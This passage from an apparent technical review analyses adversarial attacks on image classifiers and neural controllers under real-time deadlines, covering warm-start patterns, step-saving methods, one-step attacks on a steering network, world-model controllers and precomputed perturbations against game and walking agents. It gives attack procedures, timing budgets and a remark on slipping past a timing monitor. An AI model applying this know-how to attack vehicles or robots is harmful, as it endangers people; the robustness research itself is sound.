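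In a different test by Guesmi and colleagues, which fixed the time at 40 ms per MNIST image, the attack seems to have been limited more by how far its steps could move the pixels. When it started from zero noise, accuracy was 52.5% with a bound of 0.2 and 51.2% with a bound of 0.3, as one would expect if the steps rarely changed a pixel by more than 0.2. When it started from random noise, which grows with the bound, accuracy fell from 41.9% at 0.2 to 17.6% at 0.3.

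More recent figures also suggest that a few steps can achieve much of what a longer attack would, if they are large enough. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) used steps of a quarter of the bound against twelve classifiers trained to resist attacks. On each, at least half of the attacks that eventually succeeded did so by the third step. Attacks on an undefended ImageNet classifier also took a median of three steps.

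Choosing a step size is harder when the attack loop runs until time is up. The rule α = ε/K requires the attacker to know the number of steps K beforehand, but here K depends on how fast the computer runs. The attacker can instead take a first step large enough to reach the bound and then smaller ones, much as Auto-PGD does. The perturbation then has its full size whenever the loop stops. Guesmi and colleagues did not test this approach.

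### Starting from a stored pattern

Guesmi and colleagues' remedy is a warm start called ROOM (real-time online-offline model). It relies on the observation that perturbations which turn one class of image into another tend to look alike. On MNIST the resemblance is visible, because the perturbation changes the strokes of one digit towards the shape of the other.

The attacker prepares one pattern for each pair of a source class (what the image shows) and a target class (what the classifier should answer). For a pair such as "3" and "8", the preparation runs as follows:

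1. Collect m images of a 3 and run a complete attack on each, with 8 as the target.
2. Subtract each original image from its attacked version, which leaves m perturbations.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between every two perturbations. This is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely their values rise and fall together.
4. Add up each perturbation's correlations with all the others, and store the one with the highest sum.

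The stored pattern is a perturbation from one of the images, the most typical of the set, rather than an average. With a bound of 0.2 on MNIST, the highest-scoring pattern brought accuracy below 20%, while the lowest-scoring one left it at up to 90%. Larger sets of images tended to yield better patterns.

When a new image of a 3 arrives, the attacker adds the stored pattern and uses the available time to take gradient steps from there. After ten steps on MNIST, the classifier's accuracy was 13.7%, compared with 47% from a random start and 84.9% from the unmodified image. The advantage was smaller on the photographs in CIFAR-10. After one step, accuracy was 48.8% from the stored pattern and 62.1% from a random start, and after four steps the difference was only 2 percentage points.

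Part of this gain comes from the stored pattern's size, since many of its values probably lie at or near the bound already. Two steps from zero on MNIST can produce a change of at most 0.063, while the pattern may be several times larger before any steps are taken. The random start is a fairer comparison, but its values lie on average only halfway to the bound. Guesmi and colleagues did not report the result of a single full-size step, which would show how much the pattern's content adds beyond its size. They also did not report the pattern's effect without gradient steps, which would show how much the online steps add.

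The attacker needs the classifier's weights and sample images of each source class. The attacker also needs to know the new image's class before taking the first step, because the choice of pattern depends on it. Running the image through the classifier gives the class but takes some of the available time.

Storing the patterns can also become a problem. Ten classes need only 90 patterns, one for each pair of original and target classes. ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes need 999,000, which take up about 150 GB at one byte per value. An attacker who chooses a single target class needs only 999 patterns, or about 150 MB.

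A steering network has no classes, so an attacker would have to group its camera images some other way, such as by the direction of the road. These experiments cannot show whether perturbations within such a group resemble each other as much as those for handwritten digits do.

### Frame rates from an old graphics processor

The accuracies in the table depend on the number of steps and would be the same on any computer, but the frame rates depend on the hardware. Guesmi and colleagues measured them on a Tesla K80, a graphics processor that Nvidia launched in 2014, so the absolute speeds are out of date. The relative speeds of the methods might still hold, but they do not agree well with the step counts.

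On CIFAR-10, the warm start fooled 60% of images at 200 images a second, while ordinary PGD fooled as many only at 1.4 images a second. The warm start therefore took 5 ms per image instead of 714 ms, which makes it more than 140 times faster. Guesmi and colleagues give an average factor of 12 for all their experiments with PGD. The warm start saved less than one step, which cannot account for the 709 ms difference. Ordinary PGD fooled 59% of the images after two steps from zero, while the warm start fooled 51% after one step and 73% after two.

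The MNIST timings conflict. Within 0.8 ms per image and a bound of 0.25, the warm start reportedly made the classifier mislabel every image. With 40 ms per image, fifty times as long, and a larger bound of 0.3, it left 6.8% of images correctly classified.

The step counts also allow an estimate of how long one step took. On MNIST, the accuracies after 40 ms lie between those for ten and 40 steps, so one step took about 1 to 4 ms. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies after 80 ms lie between those for two and four steps, so one step took about 20 to 40 ms. By these estimates, one step would not fit into the 0.8 ms and 5 ms that correspond to the headline frame rates. The loop would still have carried out one step, because it checks the clock only before starting a step.

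Another possible explanation is that the timed runs used different step sizes, or they may have processed many images together and divided the time among them. Graphics processors also make timing difficult, because a program can start a calculation on one and read the clock before it has finished. In any case, the table of steps is more reliable than the timings.

Carlini and Wagner's attack was also too slow for a control loop, even with the warm start. On MNIST, the warm-started version fooled 67% of images at two images a second, a speed at which the ordinary version had no effect. On CIFAR-10, Guesmi and colleagues compared the two versions, allowing each 10 seconds per image.

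### Several updates from one full pass

A warm start reduces the number of steps an attack needs. Another approach is to reduce the computation in each step. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a method, YOPO, for adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. This training is slow because it repeatedly runs an attack on every training image.

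YOPO separates the network's first layer f₀ from the rest. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation δ is a product of two parts:

gradient = p · ∇f₀(x + δ)

The factor p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing it requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network. The second factor involves only the first layer and takes little compute. In each of m rounds, YOPO computes p once and keeps it fixed for n updates of the perturbation. Ten updates can then take five full passes instead of ten.

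In many image networks the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, so its derivative ∇f₀ is the same everywhere. With p fixed, all n updates therefore go in the same direction and add up to one PGD step n times as large. For such networks, YOPO with five passes and two updates each is five-step PGD with twice the step size, and its benefit to an attacker is the greater reach.

Guesmi and colleagues compared YOPO with PGD under equal time limits, and their results are consistent with this interpretation. The table shows accuracy under attack, with a bound of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

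| Start | MNIST, 40 ms: PGD | MNIST, 40 ms: YOPO | CIFAR-10, 80 ms: PGD | CIFAR-10, 80 ms: YOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 51.2% | 44.6% | 30% | 19% |
| Random | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 17% |
| Stored pattern | 6.8% | 3.7% | 12% | 8% |

YOPO helps most when the perturbation starts at zero and has the furthest to grow. Starting ordinary PGD from the stored pattern works better than YOPO from either of the other starts, and combining the stored pattern with YOPO works best. But with a smaller bound of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, adding YOPO to the stored pattern made the attack slightly worse, raising the classifier's accuracy from 15% to 16%.

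Zhang and colleagues report a much larger saving in training time, but much of it is unavailable to an attacker. Training a large CIFAR-10 network took 2,713 minutes with ten-step PGD and 476 minutes with YOPO, using five passes with three updates each. The two networks were about equally robust, with 47.0% and 48.0% accuracy respectively against a 20-step attack. Five-step PGD takes about as much computation as this version of YOPO for each run through the training images, yet training with it still took 1,574 minutes. YOPO was presumably faster because it needed fewer runs, since it also uses every full pass to update the network's weights. An attacker doesn't update the weights, and so can save time only on the passes.

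### Skipping layers that have barely changed

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, look for savings in every layer of the network. One small PGD step hardly alters the image, so many layers receive nearly the same input as in the step before. Their method, Spiking-PGD, computes for each layer the relative change in its input a between step t − 1 and step t:

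‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖

If the change is above a threshold ρ, the program computes the layer's output as usual. If it is below, the program reuses the output from the previous step. A higher threshold saves more work and makes the gradient less accurate. The first step has nothing to reuse and always runs in full. (The algorithm printed in 2025 had this condition the wrong way round, and Hou and colleagues corrected it in the conference version of 2026.)

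In the backward pass, software that computes gradients automatically treats a reused output as a constant, so the gradient stops at that layer and never reaches the image. Hou and colleagues therefore pass the gradient back through the layer's weights explicitly, as if the program had just computed the output. Without this correction the attack was much weaker, especially when little computation was allowed.

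The measurements show that the inputs to a network's layers change less in later steps of an attack, which leaves more to reuse. In an ordinary 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, the inputs changed by between 1% and 47% from the first step to the second. Nine steps later, no layer's input changed by more than 10% from one step to the next. In a network trained to resist attacks, the changes were below 1% by then.

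The gradients are less stable. In Hou and colleagues' figures for the ordinary network, the gradient still changed by more than 40% between steps in 11 of the 18 layers late in the attack. This contradicts their statement that the gradients, too, quickly become very similar. In the robust network, the changes were about 20% or less. Reusing an old gradient to skip the backward pass would therefore be risky against an ordinary network.

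Spiking-PGD was more effective than shortened versions of PGD and related attacks on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. It led at every level of computation, and by the widest margin when computation was most limited. The 2026 version of the paper adds a comparison with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. AutoAttack did worse than the others when given the same amount of computation.

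Some of that lead may again be due to step size. Hou and colleagues kept the competing attacks' original settings except for the number of steps. The reference attack had 20 steps, so PGD at 10% of the computation had two. With Mądry and colleagues' usual step of 2 and a bound of 8, two steps can move a pixel by at most 4. Spiking-PGD can take many more steps for the same number of operations, so it can still reach the bound. A comparison with two steps of 4 would have been fairer.

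Hou and colleagues also measure computation by counting operations and give no times in milliseconds. The savings they describe are in the forward pass, and the backward pass still has to go through the reused layers. If the two passes take equally long and the method skips 80% of the forward work, a step still takes about 60% of its normal time. Comparing each layer's input with the previous one and keeping all the outputs in memory add to that time.

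The method also suits short deadlines poorly because it saves the least computation in the early steps, when the layers' inputs change most. An attacker with time for three steps has to compute all of the first and most of the second, while one with time for 20 can expect to reuse many earlier results.

Spiking-PGD can also reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, though by less than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, it achieves comparable performance with 30% of the computation, and the text attributes "under 30%" to one setting. In the detailed results, that setting used 44% of the computation and reached a robust accuracy of 47.5%, against 48.8% for ordinary PGD. The setting that used 28% reached only 43.7%.

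Spiking neural networks pass signals along as brief pulses and process each image over several time steps. Attacks on them are slower still, because each gradient has to account for all the time steps. In *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks Through Timestep-Level Backpropagation*, Kang, Kim and colleagues consider the usual gradient attacks on these networks impractical for real-time use and propose using fewer time steps.

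### Stopping when the attack goes in circles

The method in *Stop Walking in Circles!* saves whole steps. In PGD with a fixed step size, each perturbation depends only on the one before it. If a perturbation repeats, the attack will keep going through the same sequence without finding anything new.

When no perturbation within the bound changes the label, the attack often starts to repeat itself. The gradient pushes a pixel past the bound, the projection puts it back, and the attack ends up alternating between two points on the boundary. Longer cycles also occur. The program computes a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops as soon as a fingerprint recurs or the label changes. It gives the same verdict on every image as a full run.

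The twelve robust classifiers each faced up to 1,000 steps per image. On eight of them, stopping at cycles cut the total number of steps by about 90% or more. On two it saved less than half, and on the remaining two almost nothing. These four are typical:

| Classifier | Median steps when the attack succeeds | Median steps when it fails | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 3 | 33 | 96% |
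| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 3 | 82 | 91% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-ConvStem | 3 | 578 | 42% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 2 | 1,000 | 2% |

On the last of these, at least half of the failed attacks ran all 1,000 steps without repeating themselves, and the checks slowed the whole run by about 2%.

Nearly all of the steps saved come from images on which the attack never succeeds. On the first classifier, ordinary PGD used about 5.97 million steps for the whole test set, of which successful attacks took about 7,600, or 0.1%. Cutting the other 99.9% saves enough computation to make much longer evaluations practical for a developer who wants to measure robustness.

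An attacker with a deadline gains very little from stopping a failing attack once it begins to cycle. Of the twelve classifiers, the one above with a median of 33 steps is where failing attacks stop soonest. If there is time for only 12 steps, the deadline will usually end a failing attack long before it completes a cycle. When a cycle does appear in time, the attacker can use the remaining steps to restart from a random point. In the 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which allowed 500 steps per image, such restarts lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

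### Why a lower average can still miss deadlines

Both methods from 2025 reduce the total computation over many images. In an evaluation, an attack can use the time saved on easy images for hard ones. This is not possible in a control loop, because the next image has not arrived yet and the deadline for the current one is fixed.

Suppose an attack needs three steps on half of the camera images and 13 on the other half, for an average of eight. If the controller leaves time for 12 steps, the attack would run out of time on half of the images, even though its average is below the limit. The relevant figure is the share of images on which the attack finishes within the deadline, and neither method's published results include it.

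Spiking-PGD has the same difficulty within a single step, since the number of layers it can reuse depends on the image. In the worst case it computes every layer and also makes all the comparisons, which takes longer than an ordinary step. An attacker who must be certain of finishing has to plan for that case and so gains nothing from the method. With a loop that checks the clock, the attacker can fit in extra steps on most images and loses a little time on the rest.

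Hard images are also likely to come in groups. Consecutive images from a car's camera show almost the same scene, so if the attack fails on one, it will probably fail on the next few. Meanwhile, the controller receives weak or ineffective perturbations and has time to correct the car's course. An attack that succeeds on 80% of images may therefore do less harm when its failures are grouped than when they are spread evenly.

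A classifier's accuracy can understate how well a shortened attack would work against a controller. An attack that moves an image most of the way towards a wrong label counts as a failure because the label hasn't changed. A steering network has no such threshold, so a perturbation that is half finished when time runs out may still turn the wheel part of the way.

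## One gradient step per frame against a steering network

An attack on a steering network may need only one gradient step per image, because even a partial perturbation can turn the wheel. *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023) attacked a small network this way while it drove in a simulator, and the car left the road within seconds. More recent experiments on larger controllers suggest that extra steps do more damage, but the published averages do not show how much more.

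The network, designed by Nvidia, turns an image from a front camera into a number between −1 (steer left) and 1 (steer right). It has about 2.9 million weights and, judging by its layer sizes, needs roughly 144 million multiplications per image, about a twelfth of what the Yahboom's ResNet-18 needs. Wu and colleagues trained three copies on a total of 32,000 images of human driving, one for each of two simulators and one for a real Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot. All three were vulnerable. The published measurements come from the Udacity driving simulator.

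### A loss without a correct answer

A live attacker has no recording of a human driver's steering angle for each image. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the network's own output on the clean image as correct, as Tekgul and Marchal do. They argue that a network too inaccurate for this would be dangerous even without an attacker.

With this substitution the gradient vanishes at the clean image, as it does for the distance loss that Schott and colleagues describe. Let f(x) be the steering output for image x, and y the reference angle. With squared error, a common training loss for such networks, the gradient is

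∇ₓ (f(x) − y)² = 2 · (f(x) − y) · ∇ₓ f(x)

If y is the network's own output, the bracket is zero. Wu and colleagues avoid this by using the output itself as the loss:

J_right = f(x)  and  J_left = −f(x)

The perturbation is then ε · sign(∇ₓ f(x)) to steer right, and the exact opposite to steer left.

The attacker does not need the human driver's angle. The bracket in the same formula is a single number, so it can flip the sign of the whole gradient but cannot change the pattern. Unless its gradient is zero, any loss computed from the network's single output leads to one of the same two perturbations. A recorded angle would only select the one that pushes the car further to the side on which the network already errs, and without it the attacker can choose either side.

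### Speed and steering deviation

Wu and colleagues report that their program processed 20 to 30 frames a second on a laptop CPU and 600 to 700 on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. If it handled one frame at a time, each frame took 33 to 50 ms on the laptop and about 1.5 ms on the card. For a controller with a 50 ms control period, the laptop could barely fit in one gradient step, and ten would take a third of a second or more. The card could fit in about 30, so only the laptop had to be limited to one.

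The table gives the average absolute change in the steering output over 800 attacks. The random noise changes each pixel by the same amount ε as the attack, but with random signs. The fourth column is the effect of the gradient step divided by its strength.

| Strength ε | Random noise | One gradient step | One step, per unit of strength | Precomputed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1448 | 1.45 | 0.0373 |
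| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.4779 | 0.48 | 0.1109 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.7329 | 0.37 | 0.1294 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 1.4895 | 0.37 | 0.1131 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 2.4469 | 0.31 | 0.1275 |

At strength 1, the gradient step changes the steering about 240 times as much as noise of the same size. Even the weakest gradient step has five times the effect of the strongest noise. At strength 8, the average change exceeds 2, the full steering range, so the attack would usually override a controller steering fully the other way.

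These figures describe steering commands. Wu and colleagues also report that the car left the road within several seconds, but they give no crash rate.

The paper never states the unit of ε. It is most likely one level on the usual 0 to 255 scale, because on a 0 to 1 scale a strength of 1 could turn a black pixel white. The paper mentions a limit of 0.03, or 8/255, which would match a strength of 8 on the larger scale. But it describes this limit as an L2 bound, meaning a bound on the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Across 153,600 input values, even the weakest attack in the table would exceed such a bound five times over, so the limit makes sense only as a maximum per pixel.

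If the unit is one level, strength 1 is the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, and rounding would erase a change of 0.1. The first row would then apply only to an attacker who can alter the image after the software has converted it to fractional values.

### A fixed pattern that stops improving

Wu and colleagues also tested a universal perturbation, which they computed beforehand from recorded driving images. It needs no gradient while the car is driving, but its effect is much smaller than that of the gradient step. At strength 1 it changes the steering by 0.1109, less than the gradient step does at a tenth of that strength. Raising the strength to 8 increases the change only to 0.1275.

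Their explanation is that one pattern cannot suit every stretch of road. It may raise the steering output in some places and lower it in others, and a stronger pattern makes both changes larger. If so, the table probably overstates the pattern's effect, because it averages absolute changes. That average counts pushes to the left and right as equally successful, but on the road they partly cancel out.

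The training may also have contributed to the plateau. Wu and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of rounds at every strength. With their settings, an update of one gradient step moves a typical value by about 0.000005, so moving it by 1 would take about 200,000 such updates in the same direction. The pattern may never have grown large enough for a bound of 4 or 8 to matter. In that case, the last two rows would show the limits of this training run rather than of universal perturbations.

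Wu and colleagues found that even a weak pattern made the car hard to control in sharp corners, where the network uses most of its steering range and has little left to compensate.

### Why one step can be enough

The main reason is that the network has a single output. An attack on a classifier has to raise a wrong label's score above the correct label's, and the best wrong label to target may change as the image changes. A steering attack only has to make one number larger or smaller, and the gradient at the clean image gives the direction.

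The second reason is that the network is close enough to linear for a full-size step in that direction to work. In a linear model with 153,600 inputs and weights of equal size, a sign step would have about 490 times the average effect of random noise. The measured ratios are of the same order of magnitude, ranging from roughly 700 at the weakest setting to about 90 at the strongest.

But the network is far from perfectly linear. The effect per unit of strength, shown in the table's fourth column, falls by two thirds between strengths 0.1 and 1 and then levels off, whereas a linear network would keep it constant. Recalculating the gradient after each of several small steps might avoid part of that fall, so it could well beat one large step at strength 1, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. At strength 4 there is less to gain, because a single step already changes the steering by more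 than the distance from straight ahead to full lock.

The third reason is that driving is closed-loop, so the attack does not need to cause a large error on any single frame if it keeps pushing the same way. Suppose a controller steers back towards the middle of the lane by 0.2 for every metre that the car is off centre (an invented figure). If the attack adds a constant 0.48 to the right, the car drifts until the correction equals the push, which happens 2.4 metres off centre, outside an ordinary lane. Random errors of the same size would change direction from frame to frame and mostly cancel out. The real outcome may be worse if the car drifts into positions that its training did not cover.

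### Where one step falls short

A steering network trained on single-step attacks could presumably learn to withstand them but remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks, as Mądry and colleagues' classifier did.

Other kinds of training can defeat longer attacks too. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) attacked r2Dreamer, a world model, which is a network that a controller uses to predict how the scene will change after each action. They used PGD to make the model mistake its starting position for a different one. In 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task, the model then preferred a sequence of actions that suited the false position. After they retrained the part that processes the image, this happened in only 7% to 15% of cases.

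The single step is also less suitable when the attacker wants something more specific than "further left". With one output, the attacker can still hit a chosen steering angle by adjusting the perturbation's strength, though this takes a few extra forward passes. When the network has several outputs, a perturbation that changes one usually changes the others, so the attacker has to balance them. *UniAda* (2026) does this for steering and acceleration together, using weights that adapt during the computation. A planned sequence of actions is harder still, because each action changes the image that determines the next one.

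Even an attack with many gradient steps may not reach a precise target. Rathbun and colleagues attacked Cosmos 3, a large world model trained on real robot data, and tried to shift its internal picture of one scene to that of another. After PGD, about half of the squared distance to the target remained. In closed-loop robot planning tests, they recomputed the attack at every control step. Untargeted perturbations reduced the success rate of every model, while those targeting a false position worked less well on Dino WM, which also receives the true state of its surroundings.

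Extra steps can increase the error of a single output. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the part of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, that estimates the distance to the car ahead. For cars within 20 metres, FGSM caused an average error of 18.3 metres and Auto-PGD caused 34.5 metres. Auto-PGD also caused roughly twice as much error as FGSM at longer distances.

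The video was recorded, however, so the estimates did not affect the driving. When a car is less than 20 metres ahead, an error of 18 metres may already be enough to cause a collision, in which case the additional 16 metres would make no difference. In the same study, a stop-sign detector still scored 95% under Auto-PGD, compared with 73% under FGSM and 70% under random noise. Auto-PGD is an optimised attack and still did worse than noise, so it probably failed for some reason other than its number of steps.

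### Steering error and lost performance

The change in a controller's output can be a poor measure of the damage an attack does. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two modern driving systems in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, at 20 decisions a second. One of them, Transfuser, scored 100 on its route without an attack. Its score fell to 23.4 when every camera image contained faint ghost objects that changed each pixel by at most 4 levels. It still completed the whole route and stayed slightly closer to the middle of the lane, at 0.20 metres on average instead of 0.23.

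CARLA's scoring rules explain the difference. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.65 for hitting a fixed object. A score of 23.4 on a completed route corresponds to two collisions with vehicles and one with a fixed object (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.234). Measuring only steering deviation or lane position would have missed all three collisions.

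The scores are too noisy for fine comparisons, because Sahu and colleagues used a single route and one extra collision takes away 40% of the score. With the ghost objects in every fourth frame, the weaker perturbation left a score of 1.1 and the stronger one 21.6, which is hard to explain except by chance. The attacks also used no gradients of the driving system, so the results don't show whether one gradient step works better than several.

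The attacker's choice of objective can matter a great deal for systems with more complicated outputs. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked driving planners that generate possible routes and choose among them with a separate component, the scoring head. One attack raised the planner's own training loss and reduced its driving score by 16% to 34%. Another used PGD with the same bound of 8/255 but targeted the scoring head, and reduced the score by 40% to 80%. With Nvidia's steering network, the two losses would have produced the same pattern of changes or its exact negative. The benchmark, NAVSIM, scores each plan in a short simulation without feeding the planner new camera images, so errors could not build up.

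### One step against ten on world-model controllers

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares one gradient step with ten under the same bound and measures how well the controller performs its task. The attacks target four controllers from the Dreamer family, which compress each camera image into an internal state that also retains information from earlier ones. One network uses this state to choose the action, and another, the critic, uses it to estimate future reward. The 20 simulated tasks include pressing a button with a robot arm, balancing a pole and walking.

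Without a correct action to refer to, the attacker again needs a substitute loss, and here there are several places to aim at. Zhang and colleagues tried five:

- moving the choice of action away from the one on the clean image
- making the controller less certain of its action
- lowering the critic's estimate of future reward
- moving the internal state away from its clean value
- widening the gap between the state inferred from the image and the state that the controller had predicted

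Lowering the reward estimate did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of controller and task, and making the controller uncertain did the most in 28. A lower reward estimate often led to a worse action in these tests, although Tekgul and Marchal had warned that it does not necessarily do so.

The single step had size ε, and each of the ten steps had size ε/10, the smallest size that meets the reach condition. This puts the ten-step attack at a slight disadvantage, because pixels whose gradient changes sign during the attack don't reach the bound.

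Zhang and colleagues' procedure, as printed, starts at the clean image, where two of the losses (the distances from the clean action and the clean state) have no gradient. Random sampling inside the controller may still produce some gradient, but its direction depends partly on chance. For these two losses, a gap between one step and ten could simply reflect a wasted first step.

Zhang and colleagues measure performance by averaging the task score over a range of perturbation strengths. A score of 1 means full performance at every strength, and 0 means total failure. The following figures are for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four controllers on average.

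| Tasks | Random noise | Least harmful loss | Most harmful loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.873 | 0.651 | 0.468 |
| Balancing, walking and similar | 0.819 | 0.421 | 0.350 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ten-step attacks did the most damage. They show this only as curves. Each figure in their tables averages the one-step and ten-step results, so readers can't tell from the tables how much the nine extra steps reduced the controller's performance.

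The averages do limit how harmless the single-step attack can have been. The lowest average for R2-Dreamer is 0.350. If the ten-step attack had reduced performance to zero at every strength, the single-step attack would have to average 0.70 to give that figure, which is still clearly below the 0.819 under random noise. The ten-step attack cannot have been that destructive at the smallest strengths, so the single-step average must have been below 0.70.

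A search for the strongest attack settings also suggests that more steps are not always worthwhile. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to choose the attack type, the bound, the number of steps and several other settings for each task. On DreamerV3, a controller of the same family, the chosen settings reduced reward roughly twice as much as those from a baseline search. The best settings used from 4 to 24 steps, depending on the task. The search also penalised long running times, so a low step count may mean that further steps added little or that they took too long for what they added.

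Taking extra steps may force an attacker with limited time to skip some frames. Zhang and colleagues' tests on four of the tasks show how much this can weaken the attack. With R2-Dreamer, the average over the five losses was 0.52 when they attacked every frame, 0.74 when they attacked every second frame and 0.93 when they attacked every fourth. Random noise on every frame left 0.91. If ten steps take so long that the attacker reaches only every fourth frame, most of the damage disappears, and one step on every frame is probably the better choice.

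Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the controller's memory. They approximate the error in the current action as a sum over all perturbed images so far, each weighted by how much of it remains in the internal state. Clean images in between let the state recover. An attack on the first half of a run also did more damage than one on the second half (0.71 against 0.78), which fits this account. But a simulated walker that falls over early also loses the reward for the rest of the run, so part of the difference may come from early falls rather than the controller's memory.

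## Perturbations computed in advance against game-playing and walking agents

An attacker who computes the perturbation before the controller starts running has no deadline. The fixed pattern that Wu and colleagues tried against a steering network was weak, but fixed patterns work much better against agents that play video games. Tekgul and Marchal showed this in 2021 with three Atari games and two simulated walking tasks. Their timings also suggest that an attacker would have time for several gradient steps against these agents, although their paper rules out iterative attacks.

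The games were Pong, Breakout and Freeway, and each had one agent trained with DQN, one with PPO and one with A2C. A DQN agent estimates the future score for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO and A2C train a critic and a policy that outputs the action directly. In the walking tasks, Walker2d and Humanoid, a PPO agent moves the joints of a simulated body and observes a list of sensor values instead of an image.

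### Building one pattern from a recorded game

The attacker needs a copy of the agent's network and a recording of one game. For a DQN agent, the preparation runs as follows:

1. Keep only the recorded states in which the choice of action matters. The program converts the agent's estimates for all actions into probabilities and computes their variance. A state stays in the set if its variance is at least average, which means that the agent clearly prefers some actions to others.
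2. Start with a pattern r that is zero everywhere.
3. Add r to a state and check which action the agent now prefers. If the action has changed, go on to the next state.
4. If the action is still the same, compute the smallest extra change that makes the agent switch. Add it to r and clip every value to the bound ε.
5. After the last state, count how many states now lead to a different action. Stop if the share has reached 95% or the number of rounds has reached its limit, and otherwise go through the states again.

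Repeated rounds are necessary because a change made for one state can undo the effect on an earlier one.

For step 4, Tekgul and Marchal use a method called DeepFool. Let g be the gap between the estimates for the preferred action and its closest rival, and let w be the gradient of the rival's estimate minus the gradient of the preferred action's estimate. In a linear network, the shortest change that closes the gap is

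Δr = (g / ‖w‖²) · w

because it raises the rival's estimate, relative to the other, by exactly g. A real network is not linear, so DeepFool repeats the calculation until the action changes. With an invented gap of 0.3 and a gradient of length 2, Δr has length 0.15. Spread evenly over the 28,224 input values of an Atari agent, that is less than 0.001 per value, under a tenth of a bound of 0.01. The pattern can therefore absorb many such additions before clipping gets in the way.

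An Atari agent bases each decision on four frames. One version of the attack prepares a separate pattern for each frame. Another uses a single pattern for all four, computed by averaging the gradient over the frames.

Tekgul and Marchal compared both with a simpler method from *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It averages the gradients from the first states of a game, multiplies the sign of each entry by ε and adds the result to every later state. The attacker has to repeat this in each new game. Tekgul and Marchal also computed the averaged gradient from their recorded game, so it too was a stored pattern.

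### How many gradient steps would have fitted

The table shows how long each attack took against the DQN agent in Pong and the Walker2d agent, measured on a workstation with an Nvidia Quadro P5000 graphics card.

| Attack | Pong: preparation | Pong: online cost | Walker2d: preparation | Walker2d: online cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 1.3 ms | none | 0.31 ms |
| Averaged gradient, new for each episode | none | 5.3 s | none | 20 ms |
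| Averaged gradient, stored | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | 0.02 s | 0.029 ms |
| Four patterns | 36 s | 0.027 ms | – | – |
| Single pattern | 138 s | 0.027 ms | 8.8 s | 0.029 ms |
| *Time available (T_max)* | | *16.3 ms* | | *7.9 ms* |

A Walker2d state contains only one observation, so the four-pattern and single-pattern versions are the same there.

The stored patterns take up less than 0.2% of the available time in Pong. They would also go undetected by the kind of timing monitor that Nguyen and colleagues proposed, since the controller's processing time hardly changes.

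FGSM also fits easily. If each gradient step takes as long as FGSM, 12 steps fit into the 16.3 ms available in Pong and 25 into the 7.9 ms available in Walker2d. There is time for seven steps against the PPO and A2C agents in Pong (2.1 ms each in 15.7 ms) and 22 against the Humanoid agent. With steps of 0.00083, a 12-step PGD attack on the Pong agent with 16.3 ms available could therefore reach a bound of 0.01 before the deadline.

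Whether iteration is too slow therefore depends on the network, the hardware and the number of iterations. In Pong, the 1,000 iterations that Carlini and Wagner recommend would take 1.3 seconds, or 78 frames. A dozen iterations fit within one frame because the agent's network is small, and computing and carrying out an action takes only about 0.4 ms per frame.

Extra gradient steps would have helped the attacker little in this experiment, since FGSM alone made the undefended DQN agent lose Pong 21 to 0. They might have helped at smaller perturbation bounds or against agents trained to resist attacks, but Tekgul and Marchal didn't test any iterative attacks.

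Computing a new averaged gradient takes 5.3 seconds, but the attacker does this only once per game and could let the game continue in the meantime. Tekgul and Marchal calculate that the pattern would then be ready after 102 decisions on average, which might weaken the attack. In Walker2d the wait is 20 ms, about three frames, and would hardly matter over a whole walk. The calculation could probably be faster, because the gradients for different states don't depend on each other and can be computed as one batch.

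### Frames already in the agent's memory

Tekgul and Marchal also object that attacks that compute a new perturbation for each state would require changing the agent's memory. When the newest frame arrives, the earlier frames of the same state are already stored there. FGSM computes a change to all four frames at once, so the attacker would have to rewrite the stored ones. An attacker with that much access could replace the agent's memory and would need no adversarial perturbation.

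A stored pattern avoids the problem because the attacker adds it to each frame as it arrives, before the agent saves the frame. A single pattern can always be applied this way. Four patterns, one for each position in the state, can be applied this way only if each frame keeps its position, as it does when the agent collects four new frames for each decision. With a sliding window, the newest frame later becomes the second newest but still carries the pattern for its original position.

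A gradient-based attack can also avoid the problem by changing only the newest frame. The attacker computes the gradient with the stored frames held fixed, and the perturbed frame then enters the memory. PGD could do this as easily as FGSM. Tekgul and Marchal did not try changing only the newest frame, and their FGSM results assume an attacker who can change all four. The problem does not arise in the walking tasks, because the state contains only one observation, although their paper still lists access to the memory as a requirement for FGSM.

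### Loss of score in the games and in walking

With perturbations limited to 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels out of 255, every attack reduced the Atari agents' scores to almost nothing, except for the PPO agent's in Freeway. The scores are averages over ten games.

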